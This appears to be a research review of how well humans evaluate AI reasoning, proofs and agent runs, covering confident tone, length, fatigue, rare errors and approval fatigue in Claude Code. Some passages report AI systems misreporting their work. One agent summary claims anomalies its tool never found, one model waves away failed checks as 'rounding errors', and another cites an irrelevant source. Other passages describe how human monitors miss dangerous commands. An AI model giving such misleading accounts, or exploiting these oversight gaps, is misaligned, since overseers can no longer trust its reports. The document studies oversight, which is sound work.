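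Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about an AI's written reasoning. For each question, they saw a marked sentence and four earlier sentences, and had to pick the only earlier sentence whose removal would change the marked one. They also saw how the changed sentence would begin. On average they were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. People who took longer over a question were no more likely to get it right.

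One question asks how far James runs if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The marked sentence gives the length of a sprint, and the correct choice for its source is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When the researchers removed that sentence, the model went on to something else. Another of the four candidates looks like the obvious source because it restates the problem, including the 60 metres. Removing it had no such effect, probably because the model could still read the distance in the original question.

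Majority voting didn't help much. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that choice was correct on ten (40%). The paper's abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions. Participants scored 38% on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and 21%, slightly worse than guessing, on reasoning from Qwen3.

This result is limited evidence about error checking, because both models had solved all the problems correctly and nobody was looking for mistakes. A participant who chose the sentence with the 60 metres had found the fact that must hold for the marked sentence to be true, which is what an error checker should look for. The study shows that people cannot tell from the text alone what made a model write a sentence. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so even a reader who finds every step convincing may be wrong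 about what produced the answer.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) provides some more direct evidence that readers lose track of an argument. The researchers showed nine experienced users a reasoning text with errors and asked them to explain it and find the errors. Four reported that they could not connect premises to conclusions when the text branched or revised earlier statements. Others complained about its length and the lack of a summary. This small survey covered people's difficulties and did not measure how many errors they found.

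### Experts grading proofs

Mathematical proofs allow a stricter test, because evaluators judge the argument itself and share standards for what makes it valid. Three research groups collected expert verdicts on AI-written proofs and had some of the proofs graded twice.

In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 graders judged proofs as correct or incorrect, mostly for problems from school and university competitions. The graders had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection for it. For the ProofBench dataset in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), five experts with similar experience graded proofs on the olympiad scale of 0 to 7 points. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), graders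 with doctorates in mathematics or comparable qualifications judged proofs in university mathematics and had to name the first substantive error in every proof they rejected.

| Study | Proofs | Graded more than once | Agreement between graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 5,062 | About 10% | 90.4% on correct or incorrect |
| Ma and colleagues | 435 | 41% | 87.5% within one point |
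| Fang and colleagues | 600 | 180 | 89.4% on accept or reject (kappa 0.77) |

About 43% of the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus were correct, so chance alone would produce about 51% agreement. The observed agreement of 90.4% therefore corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.80, which is good but only slightly higher than the kappa of about 0.77 for graduate students who judged whether a phone agent had succeeded.

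Dekoninck and colleagues also estimate how often a single grader is wrong. If every grader errs with probability p, and errors are independent, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p = 5%. The true rate could be higher, since flaws that both graders miss don't lower agreement. Shared misses are plausible here, because for much of the project graders saw a language model's list of possible problems. The researchers found no sign that this list moved graders' verdicts closer to the model's, but two graders who relied on it could both have missed a flaw it left out.

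The ProofBench figure is more generous than the other two because it counts scores one point apart, such as 4 and 5, as agreement. Those scores would be opposite verdicts in the Open Proof Corpus, where a proof needs at least 5 points to be correct. Many of the ProofBench proofs also scored very low, with an average of 1.26 points in the hardest competition, and graders who give most proofs 0 or 1 will usually be within a point of each other.

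Fang and colleagues collected the verdicts to check an automated grader. They deliberately included many proofs that the grader had judged inconsistently across repeated attempts, so their sample probably contains more borderline cases than usual. Parts of their description also read like a plan. The text above the results still explains how the figures "should be reported", so the numbers deserve less weight until someone else confirms them.

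### Agreeing that a proof fails, but not where

When both of Fang and colleagues' graders rejected a proof, they named the same step as the first error in 52.8% of cases (95% confidence interval 43% to 62%) and were within one step of each other in 76.9%. The rate of exact agreement is somewhat higher than the 40.3% for annotators of agent runs, who had much longer records to search.

Some of these differences may come from deciding what counts as an error, because a proof can contain a small gap early on and a serious mistake later. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore had experts read each of 888 proofs to the end instead of stopping at the first error. The experts recorded the steps with recoverable errors, such as a slip in notation, and the first step with a fatal error, which invalidates the whole argument.

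Fang and colleagues told their graders to ignore faults of style, but a missing justification can be seen as either a fault of style or an error. One grader may consider the gap easy to fill and read on to a later error, while another marks the gap as the point where the proof fails. Both would reject the proof, but they would appear to disagree about where it failed even if they had noticed the same problems.

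### A right answer from a wrong step

A proof by DeepSeek-R1, part of which Dekoninck and colleagues print, shows why checking the conclusion is not enough. It concerns positive numbers a, b and c whose product is 1, and the sum

S = (a + b)/(a + b + 1) + (b + c)/(b + c + 1) + (c + a)/(c + a + 1).

The proof concludes that S is always at least 2. With T for the sum of the three cube roots, ∛a + ∛b + ∛c, the argument is:

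| Step | Claim | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ≥ 3 − T/3 | Yes |
| 2 | T ≥ 3 | Yes |
| 3 | Therefore S ≥ 3 − 3/3 = 2 | No |

Step 3 substitutes the smallest possible value of T into 3 − T/3, which gets smaller as T grows. Steps 1 and 2 therefore show only that S is at least 3 − T/3, which is never greater than 2. For a = 8, b = 1 and c = 1/8, T is 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, so step 1 shows only that S is at least about 1.83.

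Even so, the conclusion is true. If x, y and z are the cube roots of a, b and c, then 1/(a + b + 1) is at most z/(x + y + z), since x³ + y³ ≥ xy(x + y) and xyz = 1. The three such fractions add up to at most 1, and S is 3 minus their sum, so S is at least 2. If an exam question were to find the smallest value of S, the answer key would list 2, and this solution would get full marks.

Testing numbers would not reveal the fault either. With a = b = c = 1, S is exactly 2, and with 8, 1 and 1/8 it is about 2.32. Both results support the conclusion and could make an evaluator more confident in the proof. To find the error, the evaluator has to check whether step 3 follows from the two steps before it.

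Dekoninck and colleagues measured how often models reach right answers without a valid proof, using competition problems that have a definite final answer. Requiring a valid proof lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. The two models had found the right answer about equally often, so an evaluator who saw only the final answers would have had no reason to prefer one to the other. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may have a smaller gap between right answers and valid proofs.

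### Why trained graders do better

The results for crowd workers and proof graders can be compared only roughly. The two groups read different material, and Park and colleagues knew where the errors were, while the proof studies mainly report agreement. If every grading mistake in the Open Proof Corpus was an overlooked error, and graders made these mistakes independently, each grader accepted about 9% of the flawed proofs. The crowd workers failed to report between 31% and 61% of the inserted errors. The true difference is probably smaller, because the 9% leaves out any flaw that both graders missed.

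Knowledge must explain much of the difference. Someone who has spent years on olympiad problems knows which steps are usually difficult and can often see what a proof lacks. The graders in the Open Proof Corpus could also consult an official solution where one existed. They saw many failed proofs, since more than half were wrong, whereas each crowd worker saw a single text and couldn't learn how often the reasoning was flawed.

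The grading rules probably helped with omissions in particular. Graders in the Open Proof Corpus had to reject a proof that called a step trivial when it wasn't obvious, left out long calculations, or extended a pattern without proving it. If a model skipped a step that needed an argument, they had to assume the model could not supply one. A crowd worker reading about the man on the bus had no such rule and could reasonably supply the missing step.

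A marking scheme goes further by listing what a proof should contain. In one ProofBench problem about polynomials, the scheme awards one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two points for each of three later stages. A proof with a flawed argument at the last stage can get at most five points. The grader can look for each item in turn rather than wonder whether anything is missing.

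This explanation fits an experiment that Park and colleagues ran with language models in place of people. When asked generally to find errors, the models detected 31% of omissions. When the request described the possible types of error, they detected 79%, and false alarms stayed at 20%. Asking them to look specifically for omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also raised false alarms to 50%. Ma and colleagues likewise found that automated graders came closer to expert scores when they had a marking scheme. Neither study had people grade the same work with and without such help, so we can only infer that it would help human graders.

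### Errors that trained graders still miss

Graders miss some mistakes even when the rules are clear. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements between graders in the Open Proof Corpus and found that most arose because one grader had overlooked an error, which better instructions would not have prevented. Marking schemes can also be flawed. A language model wrote the schemes in ProofBench, and experts considered about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. A scheme is also less useful when a proof takes an unexpected approach, because it describes the expected one.

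Readers get little warning that a proof is wrong. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, Dekoninck and colleagues found only 114 with a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and all but five of those came from o3. Their graders often saw reversed inequalities, confused angles in geometry and general claims based on a few simple cases, but the researchers do not report which of these mistakes graders were most likely to miss.

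Some mistakes would be easy to miss in a quick reading. Grok 3 Mini was asked to prove that certain points lie on a circle for every acute triangle. Its proof covered the equilateral triangle, where the result is simple, and then tried a few numerical examples. Where the numbers didn't fit, it attributed the mismatch to "rounding errors" and asserted the general result. A grader who accepted the examples as confirmation would not notice that the general argument was missing.

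Readers cannot find some other errors from the text alone. In more than 15 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a geometry problem from the 2004 olympiad shortlist where its argument seemed to be stuck, often in proofs that had nothing to do with geometry. A grader who looked up the problem would see that it was irrelevant, but one who trusted the citation would give credit for an unproved step.

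## Do length, confident tone and a polished final answer sway evaluators?

Language models' incorrect proofs seldom include an admission of failure, so graders see similarly confident prose whether or not a proof is sound. In experiments on single answers, people reported fewer errors when the wording was confident, and they felt surer that an answer was right when it came with a longer explanation. Hardly any of this research used agent runs, so it is partly guesswork how far the findings apply to judging long trajectories.

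### Confident wording

The evidence is strongest for tone. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues ran what was, as far as they knew, the first test of how tone affects people who evaluate language models. They had five models write 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Many of the requests began with one of four instructions: respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic; respond with authority, as if very knowledgeable; use simple language; or use complex language. Crowd workers who didn't see these instructions then evaluated the texts. One group marked errors, a second scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and complex each text was. The researchers compared the error reports with their own labels on a subset of the texts.

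| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Respond cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Respond with authority | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported the fewest factual errors in the authoritative texts, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages come from small samples, since they match 6 errors in 48 cautious texts, 12 in 59 texts with no instruction and 14 in 57 authoritative ones. Chance could explain why they found fewer errors in the cautious texts. But even if all three kinds of text had the same error rate, differences in accuracy would not explain why crowd workers' reports fell by more than two thirds between the cautious texts and the authoritative ones. Complex language made much less difference, with workers reporting factual errors in 5.1% of the simple texts and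 4.4% of the complex ones.

The crowd workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they can't have done so often, whereas deciding whether a text sounds knowledgeable takes a few seconds. They earned £0.60 for checking two texts for seven types of error, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

However, the hidden instructions changed more than the tone, since cautious texts also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. Park and colleagues isolated tone better in their study of moral reasoning by swapping individual words to give each text one of three tones at random. Hedged texts used words such as "might" and "seems", neutral ones "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones "definitely" and "without doubt". Workers reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged texts, 47.0% of the neutral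 ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system hardly changed. Confident wording apparently made people less likely to object to the reasoning, but no more likely to accept the conclusion.

Part of the drop in reported errors under confident wording may be a drop in false alarms. Workers reported an error in about 58% of the flawed texts overall, more than for any of the three tones, so the tone figures apparently also include sound texts. But the drop was largest for texts with a missing step, which suggests that people also overlooked more real errors when the wording was confident.

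### What hedging costs

Assertive texts also tend to get higher scores. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a text seemed and how highly people rated its quality. For complexity, the correlation was 0.53. These correlations don't prove that people reward the tone, since a model with a good answer may also state it more firmly. Comparing texts by their hidden instructions is more informative. Texts written under the instruction to sound authoritative scored only slightly higher than texts with no instruction, while the cautious ones scored lowest. Refusals probably explain some of that penalty, since they rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction and lowered quality scores more than any other type of error.

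*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in four datasets of choices between pairs of texts. Expressions of uncertainty such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), which suggests that people did not prefer added certainty. In direct comparisons, plain texts did best, followed by texts that expressed certainty and then hedged texts.

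This seems to conflict with the finding that people overlook errors in authoritative texts. The difference is partly due to the tasks, since someone can miss an error in a confident text without preferring confident texts in general. It is also partly because a plain statement already sounds confident, so adding "I'm certain" could add little. Zhou and colleagues showed this with a trivia game about little-known capital cities. Twenty-five participants saw a question and only the opening words of an AI's reply, then chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up later. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time whether the reply began with an expression of certainty or a plain "The answer is". When it began with a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

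The evidence from the dataset is weaker than the evidence from the game. The percentages differ by at most about half a percentage point, and the researchers did not compare hedged and unhedged versions of the same answer. Models may hedge more when they have nothing useful to offer, in which case people had good reason to reject the hedged texts.

Further groups of 25 played 50 rounds of the game with full answers and feedback. In one version, the AI gave five wrong answers in a confident tone during the first 20 rounds, then used confident and hedged wording correctly for the remaining 30. Participants relied on the wrong confident answers 73% of the time. They made the right choice in 86% of the later rounds, compared with 98% for people whose AI had at first sounded too unsure. An evaluator who has learned that an agent's confidence means little may have trouble using that confidence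 later, even once it has become informative. Most evaluators never get such feedback, so they may not learn this at all.

People over-rely on confident wording in other languages too, according to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025). Proficient speakers rated how certain a model's answers sounded, and individual raters matched the agreed category between 79% and 93% of the time. Because readers mostly agree on how confident a text sounds, a confident wrong answer will reassure most members of a panel at once, which makes a shared error more likely.

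### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer to a quiz or exam question was correct. One experiment, with 179 participants, varied the explanation while keeping the answer the same. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a line such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

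Participants rated answers with short explanations as more likely to be right than answers with none, and answers with long explanations as more likely still. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a participant gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the researchers' statistical test gave moderate evidence that there was no real difference between the two.

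The participants knew little about the topics. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves with GPT-3.5's help, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model alone. To such readers, a long explanation is mostly a sign of effort. An expert could instead treat each extra sentence as another claim that might be false. The study had no group of experts, so it doesn't show whether length misleads them.

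*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy on another task. Twenty-eight people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without and then with the model's explanation of its earlier answer. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

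### Is a longer answer a better one?

The effect of length looks smaller when people choose between two answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) analysed HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset with about 169,000 pairs of chat dialogues. The texts people chose were on average only 2.87 words longer than the ones they rejected. Adding answer length as a separate input to the best reward model raised its accuracy in predicting people's choices from 72% to 75%. Adding a score for toxic language instead raised it to 78%.

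The average of 2.87 words doesn't show that people ignore length, because the two texts in most of these pairs were nearly equally long. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) plotted choices from the same dataset against the relative difference in length and found that people tended to favour the longer text. GPT-4 favoured longer texts more strongly. It usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer text, but often picked the longer one when people had preferred the shorter.

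Neither result shows that the preference is a mistake. A longer recipe may include the oven temperature, and a longer answer about medicines may include a warning. To see why statistics alone can't settle this, take the Bradley–Terry formula that relates reward scores to choices and add a term for length. If r₁ and r₂ are the quality scores of two answers and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ their lengths in words, the probability that an evaluator prefers the first is

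1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂ + β(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)))

where β measures how much each extra word helps. Suppose β is 0.005. Between two answers with equal quality scores, one that is 100 words longer then has a 62% chance of winning. That could be a bias towards length. But the researcher has no independent measure of quality, and estimates r and β from the same choices. If the 100 words contain something useful that the quality scores fail to capture, β will include its value. Anyone who then "corrects" for length by setting β to zero will also remove credit for the useful content.

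An experiment can avoid this by adding words that contribute nothing. Saito and colleagues describe an earlier test of automated judges in which researchers padded lists by repeating their items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded list higher more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time. The evidence for people is only indirect. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until repetition became a problem, then fell, so people seem to penalise obvious padding. Padding that restates a point in new words would be harder to notice.

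None of these findings applies directly to the length of an agent's trajectory. A run gets longer when the task is hard or when the agent repeats steps without making progress, so evaluators may reasonably treat length as a bad sign. On a long run, the text the agent writes for a reader, such as a detailed closing report, seems more likely to sway evaluators than the run's length.

### The halo effect

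A detailed, well-organised report could also improve an evaluator's opinion of the work behind it. The halo effect is the tendency for an overall impression, good or bad, to influence judgments of separate qualities. Hosking and colleagues found signs of it in how evaluators rated attention-check answers, which had been written for a different request.

When answers were paired with the wrong request, crowd workers correctly marked them down for relevance. They also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these answers, even though the mismatch didn't make any statement false and their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. They did not report more repetition or refusals, so they weren't marking every type of error indiscriminately. The researchers suspect that workers quickly decided an answer was bad and then expected to find errors in it.

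There is another possible explanation for factual errors. If a summary says "the company's profits rose" but appears under an article about a different company, whose profits fell, a reader will naturally assume the sentence refers to the company in the article and mark it as false. This explanation works less well for contradictions, because whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the article above it.

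The test also covers only bad impressions, whereas a polished answer would have to sway evaluators through a good impression that hides faults. The experiment on authoritative wording gives some evidence of this effect, but it changed the wording of the flawed sentences themselves. A test of polish would leave the flawed passage unchanged and improve the text around it.

In the same study, some workers checked a text for errors before giving it an overall quality score, while others gave only the score. The first group's scores tracked the reported errors more closely. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the checklist drew people's attention to those errors. But the first group supplied both the error reports and the scores, so a halo effect could also explain the result, with workers who generally disliked a text being harsh in both.

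Presentation may also affect which piece of work people prefer when they consider both equally accurate. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants read comments on language that demeans disabled people, some by a human annotator and some by an AI. Judging sentence by sentence, they agreed with both about equally often, 72.3% of the time on average. Asked for an overall preference, 43.9% chose the AI's comments, 23.4% chose the human's, and the rest had no preference. The paper attributes the gap to the AI's style and structure, which seems likely, though a more direct test would put both sets of comments in the same format.

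In the chat dialogues that Oprea and Bâra analysed, positive sentiment and politeness had almost no correlation with whether a text was chosen (about 0.02 and −0.01).

### An agent's closing summary

A researcher could test whether a summary makes evaluators judge a long run more favorably by writing several endings for one finished trajectory. In the Turin run, the false total of €392 could appear in one bare sentence, in a neatly formatted itinerary, or next to a remark that the agent had not confirmed the train fare. Each evaluator would see one of these endings above the same eight steps. If more evaluators passed the run with the itinerary than with the bare sentence, the formatting would be responsible. No experiment of this kind with human evaluators appears to have been published.

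*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an automated judge that had to decide whether an agent had successfully moved customer records into a database. The judge had the full trajectory, tools for inspecting the result, and a claim that an expert had found the run to be a failure. It counted the records, checked the required fields and concluded that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then deferred to the expert and returned a verdict of failure with a confidence of 0.7. The case shows that a judge can inspect the evidence correctly and still let a claim override it, although this judge was a language model rather than a person, and the claim came from an outsider rather than the agent's own summary.

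*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports the closest experiment with people. The researchers used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI places it on a board the person cannot see. The 210 participants read the exchange up to the AI's reply, judged whether the AI had placed the right piece and indicated how they would respond. The researchers changed the AI's message but kept the placement the same.

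The original messages often just repeated the person's vague description. Participants who read them accepted 78% of the wrong placements, and their estimates were no better than chance at separating right placements from wrong ones (AUC 0.50). In another version, the message described the chosen piece precisely and added an expression of doubt whenever the placement was wrong. Participants then accepted 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the right ones. They detected errors about as well as people who could see the board. The messages in the two versions differed in length by only about six words on average, so length is unlikely to explain much of the difference in acceptance.

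But the researchers put the doubts on the placements they knew were wrong, which no agent can do reliably. In another version, they based the doubts on the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than chance. Participants deferred to these doubts too, but didn't make better decisions. The wording influenced them whether or not it was informative.

A puzzle move is much simpler than a long agent run, and most of these participants had no way to check the AI's message. Someone evaluating a trajectory can compare the summary with the record, but some participants in the web-agent studies opened the record only if the result looked wrong. A well-written summary could sway such evaluators mainly by giving them no reason to open the record.

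## Do evaluators tire, and how much does limited time cost?

Evaluators who judge a run by its closing summary save a lot of time, because reading the full record is slow. The data scientists who checked flagged errors for Pisupati and colleagues needed 20 to 30 minutes per run. At 30 minutes per reading, having two evaluators read each of 1,000 runs takes 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work for one person. If the two disagree on a fifth of the runs, as evaluators did in CUAVerifierBench, a third reading of those runs adds 100 hours.

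### Hours of reading

The pace varies a lot with the kind of run and the question.

| Type of run and task | Time per run | 1,000 runs, two evaluators each |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial maintenance, full review | 8 to 12 minutes | 270 to 400 hours |
| Customer service, flagged errors only | 20 minutes | 670 hours |
| Data science, flagged errors only | 30 minutes | 1,000 hours |
| Software repair (SWE-bench), full annotation | About 2 hours | 4,000 hours |

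The reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) worked the fastest. They read 225 runs by agents that answer questions about industrial equipment and looked for hallucinations, including unsupported actions as well as claims. For each hallucination, they recorded the type, the location and a reason. Short transcripts probably explain some of the speed. The run printed in the paper has only four steps. In it, a tool for detecting anomalies in a chiller's water flow returns nothing, but the agent that writes the summary reports anomalies anyway.

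Each file also included a language model's verdict on the run, with the type and location of any hallucination. The instructions told reviewers to ignore the verdict at first, and Badave and colleagues call the review blind, but a hurried reviewer could easily have looked. Only one person reviewed each run, so the reported kappa of 0.46 measures the reviewers' agreement with the model and doesn't show how many errors they missed at this pace.

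Some records are too large for anyone to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes three investigators who had more than 70,000 messages and files to analyse, and about 1,300 very long transcripts. Even if they had split up the messages and files and spent one minute on each, those alone would have taken each investigator about 49 eight-hour days, and they had six days on site. They therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable", and spent roughly $400,000 in free credits running models.

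This way of reading also made the results less precise. The investigators merged two categories of message because their automatic classifier was poor at telling them apart. For another question, they drew 30 runs at random and found what they were looking for in nine, so the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

### Does more time help?

No published experiment appears to have given comparable evaluators different amounts of time to judge the same agent runs, so how much hurrying harms their judgments can only be inferred. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) did limit evaluators' time, but they did so to study what a model learns from the evaluators' feedback.

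The closest evidence comes from code review. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk (2009) analysed records from a training programme in which programmers reviewed their own work. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of the defects in the code. But the programmers chose their own speed and already knew the code. Someone reading an agent's transcript has to learn what the agent was doing as well as check it.

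Extra time helps evaluators little if they spend it on the wrong thing. Readers in Levy and colleagues' study gained nothing from taking longer. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the programmers who repaired silent defects did take longer, but their tests were also better targeted. Time limits probably do the most harm when the evidence lies outside the text, because hurried evaluators first skip checks such as looking up a price or running a test.

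### Tiredness over hours and weeks

People use "fatigue" for several different problems. An evaluator who accepts a flawed run at the end of the day may be tired from the session, may have lost concentration partway through one long record, may have stopped expecting errors because they are rare, or may approve runs out of habit. A break would help a tired evaluator but would do little to change a habit of approving.

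In a classic study of tiredness, *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had observers watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. This task is more like watching an agent work live than reading a transcript, because a reader can stop and reread a step.

There is surprisingly little evidence on whether people tire when labelling text. Henley and Piorkowski (2024), in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, write that annotators began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. This may well be true, but their experiment was designed to compare a new labelling tool with a spreadsheet, and they report no measure of fatigue. Ten employees of a technology company labelled chatbot conversations for 25 minutes with each tool,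 in a session of about 75 minutes. Every participant completed more labels in the second 25-minute block than in the first.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students, all native speakers of Setswana, for about ten weeks as they labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Their agreement, measured with a form of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Agreement over the whole project was 0.76, which is conventionally considered excellent but doesn't show the decline.

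The students also began to give the same label several times in a row. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, most clearly for two of the three. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot. But the length of these runs also depends on the mix of labels. If tweets come in random order and an annotator uses each label i for a share pᵢ of them, then

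average run length = 1 / (1 − Σ pᵢ²)

With shares of 43%, 42% and 15%, close to those in the finished dataset, the average run length is 1.6. With 60%, 30% and 10%, it is 1.85. A change in what people were tweeting about could therefore lengthen the runs even if annotators stayed just as attentive. An annotator who falls back on "neutral" when unsure could also lengthen them, and that would be a kind of autopilot.

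The time between the three students' labels for the same tweet best predicted their agreement. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Faster labelling did not explain the decline in agreement. The median time per tweet dropped from about 20 seconds to under nine, but the largest drop came between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high.

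Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time are in a similar state of mind. The students may also have sat together and talked, since three people working separately would rarely reach the same tweet within a minute, and this happened 901 times. The long gaps were most common in later batches, when coursework was piling up, so it is hard to separate the effect of the gap from that of waning interest. The study shows that a small team's labels can get worse over a long project, but it doesn't measure accuracy or tiredness within a day. A tweet takes seconds to label, and losing interest in short, repetitive items may have little in common with failing to keep track of a 150-step run.

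### Errors late in a long record

An evaluator could also tire within a single transcript. To measure this, a researcher would have to place the same error early in some copies of a transcript and late in others. No published study appears to have done this with human readers of agent transcripts.

In *First Come First Served*, Enrico Fregnan and colleagues (2022) tested whether the order of files affects code review. They asked 106 participants to review a change with defects in two files, and swapped the positions of those files for half of the participants. The odds of finding one of the defects were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. For example, if half of the reviewers would find the defect in the first file, about 26% would find it in the last one. Position made no difference for the other defect. The researchers also examined 219,476 proposed changes on GitHub and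 found that files near the top received more comments.

This result may not apply to agent runs. Reviewers can read the files of a change in almost any order, whereas each step of a run depends on the steps before it. An early error can also leave traces in later steps, which gives evaluators more chances to notice it than a late error would. Many evaluators also read the final summary first, so they could neglect the middle of a transcript rather than the end.

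Badave and colleagues used a model as a judge, and it tended to do better on later steps, perhaps because it had more context by then. Human readers may also benefit from added context while losing concentration, so an experiment would have to separate the two effects. One approach would be to place an error with no later consequences, such as an unnecessary purchase, at different points in an otherwise unchanged transcript.

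### When errors are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had observers search cluttered images for a target object. The observers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

| Images with a target | Targets in 1,000 images | Share missed | Targets missed |
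|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

Observers missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare, but they missed fewer in total. If the same pattern holds for agents, supervisors will miss a larger share of a more reliable agent's errors, but fewer errors will go unnoticed overall. A single unnoticed error could still wipe a database.

Searching an image takes seconds and needs no reasoning, so we can't infer anything about transcripts from the percentages themselves. The direction of the effect is more likely to hold for transcripts, because anyone who has read 50 good runs has reason to read the next one faster. This would also help explain why the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues repaired more silent defects once they had seen their earlier mistakes.

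Half of the runs in the last experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues contained an error, so people who supervise an agent that seldom fails may find a smaller share of its errors than the participants did.

### Approving by habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was designed to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and warns of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97%. Users rejected the agent's proposed plans much more often, 39% of the time.

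A high approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped reading. Suppose 10,000 requests include ten dangerous ones. An attentive user rejects all ten, plus 290 harmless ones for ordinary reasons such as preferring a different command. An inattentive user rejects one of the ten, plus 299 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of requests. The comparison with plans doesn't show that people have stopped reading either, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a request to list the files in a folder.

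Anthropic tested how often people catch dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers who were using Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automatic check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89% of the same commands, and testers stopped only six of the commands it let through.

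Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They seem to have become less alert during the session, but this explains only a small part of the failure. If they had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would still have approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, apparently because most testers were not reading closely even then.

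The decline could also reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the moment of the dangerous request at random. A tester who clicks through requests without reading gets further in the same time, so careless testers may be overrepresented among those who had already seen 50 requests.

Unlike ordinary users, the testers were also not working on their own projects, and someone who knows the files are disposable may reasonably approve a command that deletes them. Programmers might look more carefully at requests that affect their own work, or less carefully because they are busy with it. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was announcing that most individual and team accounts would no longer get these requests by default.

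Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. A language model graded the harm. Users also chose between the two modes, and some may keep manual approval on for risky tasks.

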